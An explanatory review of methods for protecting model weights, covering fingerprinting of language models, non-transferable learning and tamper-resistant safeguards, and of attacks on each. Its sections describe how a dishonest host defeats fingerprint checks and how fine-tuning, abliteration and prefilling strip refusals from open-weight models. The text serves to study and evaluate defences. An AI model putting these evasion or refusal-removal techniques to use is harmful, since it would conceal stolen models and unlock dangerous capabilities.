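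An honest accuser can also misread a statistic. On 1 January 2026 Ko, the head of a South Korean AI company, claimed that the Korean company Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required teams to train their own models from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko had found 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through a model.

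The figure was a cosine similarity, which compares only direction. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and often remain positive and fairly close together, so they tend to score highly whatever their origin. For example, the lists (1.0, 0.8, 1.2) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the second number is the lowest in one list and the highest in the other. Subtracting each list's average first would have exposed the mismatch by making the similarity negative.

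Upstage responded the next day by disclosing its training logs and intermediate versions of the model in a public session that was broadcast live. According to Digital Today, Upstage argued that the LayerNorm weights made up only about 0.0004 per cent of the model. Upstage's chief executive went too far in saying this proved the other 99.9996 per cent was different, since Ko's comparison had not covered those weights. The training records were much better evidence, because they showed how the weights had developed. Ko apologized on 3 January. A developer that keeps such records can defend itself against a false match, whichever fingerprinting method the accuser uses.

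### Attacks by a dishonest host

Designers usually test whether fingerprints survive ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning on unrelated data. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested whether they survive deliberate attempts to hide a model's origin. They assumed that a thief has the weights and sells access to the model, while the owner can check it only through chat. The thief knows which fingerprinting scheme the owner used but not the secret prompts or answers, and has no other model of equal quality, since a thief who did would have little reason to steal this one.

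They developed four kinds of attack. The simplest suppresses the model's most likely answers. A fingerprinted model has memorized its secret answer, so that answer is usually its most likely one. If the secret question were "What is the capital of France?" and the secret answer "Paris", the host could make the model avoid "Paris" and similar words at the start of its reply. The host doesn't need to know that the question is a fingerprint, but doing the same to every customer's question would spoil many correct answers.

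In a second attack, the host limits this damage by interfering only when the model's confidence in an answer is suspiciously high. Fingerprinted models often give memorized answers with far higher confidence than ordinary ones. A designer can't easily solve this by training the fingerprint less thoroughly, because later fine-tuning is then more likely to erase it.

The third attack is to filter the prompts. Schemes that search for jumbled strings produce prompts that no ordinary user would write. The host can detect them by checking how badly a small language model predicts each next token, and then refuse to answer. The fourth attack targets schemes that plant a statistical pattern, or watermark, in a model's answers on a particular subject. Nasery and colleagues found that the pattern also appeared in about 35 per cent of texts on other subjects, which let them learn part of it and suppress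 it.

These attacks were tested on ten schemes, using Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with roughly one to eight billion parameters. Four benchmarks measured model quality, covering instruction following, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Scheme | Fingerprint checks defeated | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | 95% | Under 6% |
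| Perinucleus (natural questions, unlikely answers) | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints (longer, related answers) | 100% | About 5–10% |
| FPEdit | About 90% | Under 10% |
| EditMF (invented facts about novels) | About 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama | Minimal |
| ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint (jumbled prompts) | 100% | Almost none |
| Domain-specific watermarks | 65% | 8% |

These figures come from the study's detailed tests, mostly with lenient checks that accept a secret answer anywhere in the reply. Strict checks are easier to defeat, because the host only has to change the first few words. The study's summary table gives the best result for each attack, including 100 per cent for Chain & Hash and FPEdit.

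A host that defeats most of the checks may still get caught. Chain & Hash had 128 questions in this test, so an attack with a 95 per cent success rate leaves about six secret answers. With *p* at 1/256, an innocent model would match six or more only about once in 78,000 tries. The real chance of a false match would be higher, because a lenient check looks for the right word among several in the model's answer. The watermark held up better. After the attack, 35 per cent of the answers passed a test that only 1 per cent of ordinary answers should pass, so 100 answers would give an owner very strong evidence. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that asking more questions helps the owner, but note that the host might learn the subject of the watermark and block questions about it.

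Where the attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time, the owner can no longer use the fingerprint to identify the stolen model, and the model loses little quality. The study did not cover models that use tools or reason at length before answering, which include today's strongest models, so both the fingerprints and the attacks need to be tested on those. It also did not attack schemes that require token probabilities or weights, such as EverTracer and SELF.

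### Tests of EverTracer and SELF

Xu and colleagues compared EverTracer with two older schemes by fine-tuning fingerprinted models on three public collections of instructions. The table shows the share of fingerprints that survived, with the range across the three collections. AG News and XSum are the sets of news articles that supplied EverTracer's secret texts.

| Scheme | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Falcon |
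|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 0% | 0% | 75–100% | 25–50% |
| Chain & Hash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| EverTracer, AG News | 76–79% | 19–38% | 18–89% | 72–90% |
| EverTracer, XSum | 96–98% | 91–96% | 15–94% | 82–93% |

Even EverTracer's weaker results can be useful evidence. Its threshold lets 5 per cent of unfamiliar texts pass by chance, so about five of the 100 secret texts should pass on a model that wasn't copied. If the texts are independent, the chance of 19 or more passing on such a model is about 1 in 2 million. The older schemes did badly in the same tests, but Xu and colleagues ran these tests themselves and got worse results for Instructional Fingerprinting than its designers had reported.

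EverTracer has had some testing against a hostile host. Its secret texts looked natural enough to pass the kind of filter that exposes ProFLingo's prompts. When the host randomly deleted 5 per cent of the characters in each prompt, recognition fell to 49 per cent on Llama 2 but stayed at 95 per cent on Llama 3. Pruning Llama 2 reduced recognition to between 13 and 72 per cent, depending on the method. But a thief who knew about EverTracer would probably try to make the model forget memorized texts, and Xu and colleagues say nobody has studied such attacks systematically.

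SELF tests its fingerprint against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B to move its fingerprint away from the original made the model useless before the distance reached 17, well under the threshold of 24. An attempt to disguise the model as Qwen 2.5 7B left it only 6.1 from Llama 2 and 52.7 from Qwen, even though it could barely predict text any more.

These are good results, but they come from the scheme's designers, who tried only a few attacks. A thief could also rewrite the weights in ways they did not test. For example, moving scale factors between the attention weights and the LayerNorm step before them would change the singular values that SELF measures without affecting the model's answers. An examiner who expected this could move the factors back before making the comparison. Independent attackers should look for other such rewritings before a court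 relies on SELF.

### What an owner can do with a match

An owner might start with a chat-based fingerprint and use the result to ask a court for access to the weights. Zhang and colleagues intend SELF for this second stage, in which a trusted examiner temporarily receives both models. A dishonest host could hand over a different model, so the examiner would also have to check that the supplied weights are the ones the public service uses, perhaps by comparing their answers with the service's. If the examiner confirms the match, the owner can sue, ask a hosting company to remove the copy, or end a customer's contract.

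Owners don't always want a leaked copy taken down. Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to remove the leaked Mistral model, but commented that the poster "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans to have it removed.

Fingerprints are most likely to deter a customer who has signed a contract and has money or a reputation to lose. The customer doesn't know how many secret questions its copy contains, so it can't be sure it has removed them all. An anonymous thief has less to fear, and an intelligence agency that never lets outsiders query the model has even less. Even after the owner identifies a thief, the thief can keep running the copy until someone seizes the machine or persuades the thief to stop.

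## Models trained to fail outside an authorized domain

A fingerprint does not make a stolen model less useful to the thief. Some researchers have tried to make copies less useful by training a model to work only on one kind of data, its authorized domain, and to fail on other kinds.

Suppose a developer licenses an image classifier to a postal service for reading digits on envelopes, and doesn't want anyone to use it on another company's forms. The digits are the same, but the pens, paper and scanners differ. An ordinary classifier would probably read both fairly well. In *Non-Transferable Learning* (NTL), Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) proposed a training method to prevent a model from working outside its authorized domain.

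### Rewarding errors on forbidden data

NTL trains the model to minimize

*L*<sub>ntl</sub> = *L*<sub>S</sub> − min(*β*, *α* · *L*<sub>A</sub> · *L*<sub>dis</sub>),

where

*L*<sub>dis</sub> = min(*β*′, *α*′ · MMD).

*L*<sub>S</sub> is the model's error on authorized data and *L*<sub>A</sub> is its error on forbidden data. Because of the minus sign, errors on forbidden data lower the total. *L*<sub>A</sub> has no upper limit, so without a cap the training could keep making the model more confidently wrong on forbidden data and neglect the authorized data. The cap *β*, set to 1, limits how much errors on forbidden data can lower the total, and the factor *α*, set to 0.1, controls how quickly they lower it.

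*L*<sub>dis</sub> measures how differently the model represents authorized and forbidden images. The first part of the network, the feature extractor, turns each image into a list of numbers *z*, and the last part, the classifier, uses this list to choose a digit. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares pairs of these lists using *e*<sup>−‖*z*−*z*′‖²</sup>, which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones. It adds the average for pairs of authorized images to the average for pairs of forbidden images, then subtracts twice the average for mixed pairs. The result is zero if the model represents the two sets alike, and approaches 2 if their lists form two tight clusters far apart. The scaling factor *α*′ is 0.1 and the cap *β*′ is 1.

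Because the two measures are multiplied, training gives little reward for errors on unauthorized data unless the model's internal features also differ between the authorized and unauthorized domains. Wang and colleagues explain that training might otherwise change only the classifier, which an attacker could repair with a few labelled images.

NTL was tested on five collections of digits: digits from envelopes (USPS), handwritten digits (MNIST), the MNIST digits on varied backgrounds (MNIST-M), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and computer-generated digits (SYN-D). The table shows accuracy on the forbidden collection, where guessing would score about 10 per cent.

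| Authorized | Forbidden | Ordinary training | NTL, forbidden data known | NTL, forbidden data unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | MNIST | 84.7% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| MNIST-M | MNIST | 97.0% | 11.7% | 14.7% |
| SVHN | USPS | 69.0% | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| SYN-D | MNIST | 60.4% | 10.7% | 39.2% |

The authorized data suffered little. Accuracy on USPS, for example, fell from 99.8 to 98.8 per cent when the developer knew the forbidden data.

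### When the developer doesn't know the forbidden data

The postal developer can't collect samples of every form that someone might try. For such cases, NTL trains a second network to generate variations on the authorized images, at several distances and in several directions from the originals, and treats these as forbidden. The last column of the table shows that this usually works, but the model trained on computer-generated digits could still read 39.2 per cent of MNIST.

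Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Barrier*, tried to draw a tighter boundary around the authorized domain with a method called CUTI, for "compact un-transferable isolation". They distinguish an image's content, such as the shape of a digit, from its style, such as texture and brightness. The mean and variance of a network's features capture much of the style. CUTI rescales and shifts the features of a forbidden image using these statistics from an authorized one. This creates near misses, which have forbidden content in almost the authorized style. Training alternates between teaching the model to fail on these near misses and on the original forbidden images, while rewarding correct answers on authorized data throughout.

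When the developer does not know the forbidden data, CUTI uses synthetic images instead, mixing variations made by NTL's method with images in random styles. On four collections of digit images, this reduced accuracy on forbidden data by an average of 53.5 percentage points, compared with 55.9 when the developer knew the forbidden data and 51.2 for NTL without that knowledge. Accuracy on authorized data fell by only about one point.

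A developer can also make authorization depend on a mark in the image. In one NTL experiment, the model worked only on images from the authorized collection that carried a faint pixel pattern. It correctly identified 88.9 to 98.9 per cent of these, but averaged no more than 19.2 per cent on all other images. The pattern works somewhat like the secret keys that unlock other models, but a customer who has marked images could copy it onto unmarked ones. The NTL paper leaves the problem of forgery to future work.

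### Getting past the restriction

The first NTL models withstood six standard methods for removing watermarks, but a more specialized attack, TransNTL, was much more effective. *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (Hong, Shen and Liu, 2024) reported that protected models also fail on slightly altered authorized images. TransNTL fine-tunes the model to give the same answers for altered images as for the originals, which also restores much of its ability on forbidden data. Using 10 per cent of the authorized data and no forbidden data, it improved results on the forbidden domain by up to 72 per cent. A licensed customer would normally have plenty of authorized data.

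An enclave could stop TransNTL by keeping the customer from changing the weights, but it would not stop the attack in Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, which changes only the inputs. The attacker needs 1 per cent of the authorized data, some unlabelled forbidden images, and permission to submit images and see the model's score for each possible answer. A separate network learns to give the forbidden images the style of the authorized data while keeping the objects in them recognizable.

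Xiang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and on VisDA, which pairs synthetic images of objects with real ones.

| Authorized → forbidden | Protection | Forbidden accuracy before | After disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | NTL | 9.8% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | CUTI | 9.0% | 64.7% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | NTL | 11.0% | 39.8% |
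| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | CUTI | 9.9% | 43.5% |
| VisDA, synthetic → real | NTL | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| VisDA, synthetic → real | CUTI | 10.0% | 25.4% |

For comparison, *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), a survey of these methods, reports separate tests in which an unprotected model scored 65.7 per cent on forbidden images from CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and 37.7 per cent on VisDA. The best disguises therefore recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, while the VisDA disguises recovered much less, probably because VisDA's two styles differ more.

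Hiding the model's scores would not help much. A simpler disguise, learned without the protected model's outputs, still reached 59.6 per cent accuracy against NTL and 64.0 per cent against CUTI when STL-10 was forbidden. An attacker who couldn't tell authorized images from forbidden ones could disguise them all and lose only 0.8 to 4.4 points of accuracy on the authorized images.

### Ability that is blocked but still present

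The disguise attack leaves the weights unchanged, so the protected model must already have had most of the ability needed to classify the forbidden images. This is hard to avoid when the two domains contain the same objects. A model that recognizes cats in CIFAR-10 needs some internal representation of a cat, and the training can only make it harder for cat images from STL-10 to activate that representation.

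A model with high error can also retain useful knowledge. If it reads every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3, it scores zero on those digits but distinguishes them perfectly, so an attacker only has to swap the labels. In *Non-transferable Pruning*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2024) therefore try to make the model's internal features for different classes in the forbidden domain hard to tell apart. Their loss penalizes features that separate these classes, and their method zeroes weights that matter mainly for the forbidden domain.

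They assume an attacker who has all the weights and can retrain them. To measure the model's remaining value, they fine-tune it on forbidden data, train a new model from scratch on the same data, and compare the accuracy of the two across different amounts of data. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, which is positive if the stolen model gives the attacker a head start and negative if the attacker would do better to start from scratch. Their pruned models averaged −0.54. This is a much better test than measuring accuracy before any fine-tuning, but the result comes from the method's designers, and pruning was not among the five methods that Hong and colleagues attacked in their survey.

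### Rehearsing the attack with SOPHON

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, tried to make a model hard to retrain on a forbidden task by simulating the retraining in advance. SOPHON seeks weights *θ* that minimize

−E<sub>*x*∼*A*, *φ*∼Φ</sub> *L*(*φ*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*))) + *μ* E<sub>*x*∼*S*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*)).

Here *f*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the released model, *φ* is a fine-tuning method from a set Φ, *A* is the forbidden data and *S* is the original data. E is an average and *L* measures error. The first term rewards errors on the forbidden task after fine-tuning. The second keeps the model accurate on its original task, and *μ* sets the balance between the two terms.

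No simple formula predicts how a model will perform after fine-tuning, so SOPHON fine-tunes a temporary copy for 50 updates on forbidden data and adds up the errors along the way. It then changes the original weights so that the next copy will learn less, and trains them normally on the original task. The default procedure repeats this cycle 800 times with varying fine-tuning settings.

Simply reversing the usual loss made this training unstable. If the model gives the right answer a probability *p*, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to that answer's score has size 1 − *p*, so it grows from 0.5 to 0.99 as *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.01. SOPHON instead uses inverse cross-entropy, whose gradient has size *p* and therefore shrinks as the model gets worse at the forbidden task.

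In the main test, the researchers started with a model trained on ImageNette, a small set of photographs, and tried to prevent its use on CIFAR-10. They then fine-tuned all its weights.

| Starting point | CIFAR-10 accuracy after 1 pass | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 49.1% | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Original model | 42.8% | 78.5% | 84.8% |
| NTL model | 11.7% | 72.5% | 84.4% |
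| SOPHON model | 10.0% | 10.5% | 15.2% |

After five passes through the data, NTL's protection was almost gone, while SOPHON's model was still much worse than one trained from scratch. SOPHON's model kept 96.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNette, down from 99.6 per cent. SOPHON also made an image generator harder to retrain to produce faces. After 20 passes, the protected generator's error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for one trained from scratch.

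The CIFAR-10 result depended on how the attacker trained. Deng and colleagues tried other optimizers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes. With some of them, accuracy was still rising after 20 passes, so they continued for another 30. The SOPHON model then reached 75.6 per cent with Adam and 78.8 per cent with Adadelta, which was better than training from scratch. By the paper's definition this is a partial success for the attacker, although it took about ten times as many passes. SOPHON's training had simulated only 50 updates at a time, while the attacker's 50 passes, at 250 updates each, came to 12,500.

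The 2025 survey found further weaknesses. In its tests, attackers had 10 per cent of the training data for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and up to 50 passes. The table shows the highest accuracy on the forbidden domain that each type of attack achieved.

| Protection | Before attack | TransNTL, authorized data only | Labelled forbidden data | Unlabelled forbidden data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
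| CUTI | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |

SOPHON did worst against fine-tuning on labelled forbidden data, the attack it was designed to resist. Even before the attack, its accuracy was 24.8 per cent on forbidden data and only 69.5 per cent on authorized data, so it may have suited this network poorly. CUTI's 15.9 per cent is weak evidence of resistance, because the same fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on authorized data to 13.3 per cent. The attack seems to have ruined the whole model, and a more careful attacker would have tried other settings.

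### What would make retraining slow

A more mathematical approach, model immunization, tries to shape the error on a harmful task so that fine-tuning makes slow progress. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition number, the ratio of the error's sharpest curvature to its gentlest. The paper's theory covers linear models, but it also reports experiments on deep networks.

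But a high condition number doesn't guarantee slow retraining. Take a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, whose error on the harmful task is

½(100*a*² + *b*²).

The condition number is 100. If both weights start at 1, the error is 50.5. One ordinary training step of size 0.01 changes *a* to 0 and *b* to 0.99, which reduces the error to 0.49. Removing the remaining error will take many steps, but the attacker may not care. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) makes this point generally and proposes also making the error nearly flat around the released weights, so that the first training steps barely reduce it. As with SOPHON, independent attackers would need to test whether other training methods can cross the flat area quickly.

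### From small classifiers to general language models

NTL and CUTI work poorly on harder image collections, where they can ruin a model for authorized use or barely restrict forbidden use. On DomainNet, an ordinary model in the survey classified 45.6 per cent of authorized images correctly, but NTL reduced this to 7.6 per cent and CUTI to 14.0 per cent. On Office-Home, NTL preserved accuracy on authorized images but lowered accuracy on forbidden ones only from 36.9 to 32.4 per cent.

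Language models pose a deeper problem because harmful and harmless requests often need the same skills. A program that secretly sends a victim's files to a thief uses much of the same code as one that backs up files to a remote server. If the model learns to fail only when a request sounds criminal, the user can describe the program as a backup tool, which is a disguise attack that needs no special network. If the training instead removes the ability to write code that transfers files, honest customers lose it too. NTL's distance term is poorly suited to this case because it separates the internal features that both kinds of request ought to share.

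Hong and colleagues suggest applying NTL methods to language models by treating harmful requests as the forbidden domain, but their experiments cover only images. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether SOPHON's results extend to language. They found that larger image models kept more of their original accuracy, which is mildly encouraging, but their largest classifier had only 53.9 million parameters, and its 800 training cycles required at least 40,000 simulated updates. Simulating even short attacks this often would take a lot of computation for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and a determined attacker could train for longer than the simulated attacks.

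These methods are more promising for a narrow commercial model, such as the postal classifier, if an enclave also protects the weights. They might discourage casual use outside the licence, though a customer could still disguise the inputs. In a general language model, these methods could more realistically target a narrow body of dangerous knowledge with few harmless uses than a broad skill such as programming.

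## Language models trained to resist fine-tuning

A general language model has too many uses to confine to one authorized domain, so developers have instead tried to protect particular safeguards. They want the model to still refuse harmful requests, or still lack knowledge of a dangerous subject, after a stranger downloads the weights and trains them further. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives such changes. Researchers usually measure it in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a batch of examples.

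### How little training removes refusals

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to eight billion parameters. Five of the models had extra defences against tampering. Most of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, while others used harmless data or manipulated the model's internal representations. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result it could get without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth.

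The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects whether a model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. Larger models were no safer. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised the score to 0.93 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and to 0.86 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

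The limit on lost ability matters because an attack can make a model comply with harmful requests but leave it too weak to be useful. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59 per cent.

Customers can also remove refusals by accident. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning greatly increased harmfulness in every model tested. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions, reached a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

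### Simulating the attacker's training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduces TAR ("Tampering Attack Resistance"), a method intended to make a model's refusals and its lack of dangerous knowledge last longer under fine-tuning. Like SOPHON, TAR simulates the attacker's fine-tuning while the developer is still training the model. The main version is meant to block knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

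The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard by training the model to turn dangerous text into random-looking internal representations. TAR then runs two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The outer loop checks at several points how well the attack is working, then changes the original weights to make the next attack less successful. TAR repeats this 750 times with different kinds of attack, for a total of 48,000 simulated training steps.

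TAR looks for weights *θ* that minimize

*λ*<sub>TR</sub> E<sub>*a*∼*A*</sub> *L*<sub>TR</sub>(*a*(*θ*)) + *λ*<sub>retain</sub> *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*).

Here *a* is an attack drawn from the set *A*, *a*(*θ*) is the model after that attack, and E is the average over attacks. *L*<sub>TR</sub> is high when the attack has succeeded. The two *λ*s set the balance between resisting attacks and preserving ordinary ability.

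The second term preserves ordinary ability:

*L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*) = E<sub>*x*</sub> [*L*<sub>LM</sub>(*θ*, *x*) + ‖*h*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)‖²].

*L*<sub>LM</sub> measures how badly the model predicts a harmless text *x*. The other part penalizes any difference between the model's internal representation of that text, *h*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*), and the representation it had before the loops began, *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*).

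TAR works out which small change to the attacked copy's weights would make it worse at the dangerous task, then applies that change to the original weights. This approximates an exact calculation, which would trace how each original weight affects the result of all 64 attack steps and is impractical for a model with billions of parameters.

The obvious choice for *L*<sub>TR</sub> would be to reverse the attacker's own loss and so reward the model for predicting dangerous text badly. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the simulated attacker did badly for the first few steps and then recovered. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

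*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

TAR is meant to keep the attacked model's entropy high, so that the model can only guess the next token. With four possible tokens, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has an entropy of 1.39, while one that gives 0.97 to one token and 0.01 to each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. In one long attack on the biology version, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability below one in a thousand.

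The researchers applied TAR to Llama 3 8B and tested it with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on related expert subjects. A model that guessed would score 25 per cent. The table compares TAR with RMU, an older method for suppressing knowledge.

| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks |
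|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR resisted fine-tuning clearly better than RMU, but it reduced scores on a general knowledge test by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A version of TAR for refusing harmful requests was less effective. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for the model with ordinary refusal training.

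The defence also depends on which attacks the developer thinks to include in training. One two-stage attack raised the biology score to 58.7 per cent when it had not been part of TAR's training. After the researchers added a short version of the attack to the training, the score fell to 29.7 per cent. This method is useful for fixing known weaknesses, but an attacker can look for new ones after the release.

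### Repeating the tests with small changes

TAR's designers originally claimed it could resist attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined that claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024). They also studied RepNoise, which tries to erase harmful information by pushing the model's internal representations of it towards random noise. RepNoise's designers had reported that their model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

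Qi and colleagues used the same published model, data and settings as the RepNoise study, and much of the same code. The original tests presented the training examples in a fixed order, and shuffling them was enough for some attacks to succeed. Both RepNoise and TAR also failed under some random seeds. A different training program, slightly different settings or a small change in the format of the test questions could also make a defence look much weaker.

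Tamirisa and colleagues later found one cause in their own tests. A widely used software library had replaced their random seeds with a default value, so the test attacks used data only in orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After they corrected this, TAR still consistently resisted 500 steps of fine-tuning, but results varied widely by 1,000. They also found dangerous material in the supposedly harmless training data and had to train new models. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

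RepNoise's success can depend on the random seed. The paper that introduced it, *Representation Noising* (2024), reports that with one seed the defence survived three passes through the attack data, while with another it failed after one pass at the same learning rate. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* later found the same problem. In one attack, RepNoise's harmful score (lower is better) was 9.63 with the first seed, 46.21 with the second and 42.20 with the third. A competing method, BECON, scored between 32.90 and 34.33. Judged on the first seed alone, RepNoise would have looked more than three times as good as BECON, although their average scores were almost equal.

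Qi and colleagues compare a safeguard to a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, and nobody takes it to mean that the safe can't be opened. A similar claim for a language model would have to specify the kinds of attack, the amount of training and the number of attempts. It should also report the safeguard's worst result, because an attacker can keep the most successful of many attempts.

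Hossain and colleagues later applied this kind of test to a wider range of defences. They trained three models with each of seven methods, including TAR, and attacked the resulting 21 models:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD | Average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Harmfulness of at least 0.70 on the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores fell from 38–46% to 7–9% |
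| TAR | Average harmfulness reduced from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no effect on the other two models |

They also tested a version that TAR's designers had published. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro score was about 18 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from not following the required answer format, but the model also got more questions wrong, which makes it less useful to everyone, including attackers.

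Some defences worked better when the researchers limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2 per cent of the training data harmful. With carefully chosen settings, Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own machines could enforce limits like these, but a person with a copy of the weights can ignore them. The same defences left harmfulness at 0.82 or more against full-strength fine-tuning.

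### Models meant to destroy themselves

A self-destructing model is supposed to lose its general ability when someone trains it for a harmful purpose, so that even if it no longer refuses the attacker's requests, it is not capable enough to help with them. Tamirisa and colleagues cite an early version from 2023, by Henderson and colleagues, for small language models that classify text.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe a newer method called SEAM, which links harmful and ordinary training so that progress on one damages the other. Let *g*<sub>h</sub> be the gradient of the loss on harmful text, meaning the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase that loss fastest, and *g*<sub>b</sub> the gradient for harmless text. An attacker moves the weights a small distance *η* against *g*<sub>h</sub>.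 The loss on harmless text then changes by about

−*η* (*g*<sub>h</sub> · *g*<sub>b</sub>).

SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions, which makes the product in brackets negative and the change positive. Suppose *g*<sub>h</sub> is (2, 0), *g*<sub>b</sub> is (−1, 1) and *η* is 0.1. One step reduces the harmful loss by about 0.4 and increases the harmless loss by about 0.2. After many such steps, the model should be much worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM also trains the model to predict harmful text badly and to keep giving safe refusals.

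The formula is reliable only for small steps near the released weights. Once training has moved the model farther away, the gradients may no longer oppose each other, so the damage could stop before the model becomes useless.

In a test by Kuo and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, the undefended model answered 76.6 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning, compared with 73.4 per cent for the SEAM model and 50.4 per cent for the TAR model. The researchers trained their own versions of both defences on the data that TAR's designers had used for refusals, so SEAM might do better with its original data.

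### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM both try to interfere with an attacker's training, but the attacker may not need to train the model. Kuo and colleagues tested two older classes of attack. Abliteration edits the weights directly to suppress an internal signal associated with refusal. Prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant answer, and the model continues from there. The table shows how often each attack obtained a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B on two collections of harmful requests.

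| Collection and defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ordinary refusals | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench, ordinary refusals | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 13% | 62–68% |

In the abliteration figures, a request counts as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it. A single edited version of SEAM, chosen in advance using other requests, still answered 58 per cent of the BeaverTails requests and 84 per cent of the AdvBench requests. For TAR, the figures were 6 and 30 per cent.

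TAR therefore seems much more resistant than SEAM, but some of that resistance may come from lost ability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 47.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 63.0 per cent for SEAM and 68.0 per cent for the original. The paper's tables also give two different success rates for TAR, 33 and 77 per cent, from what the paper describes as the same search on a third collection, HarmBench.

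*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. A developer might use a lot of computing power to make attackers train for longer, and attackers could still avoid training altogether.

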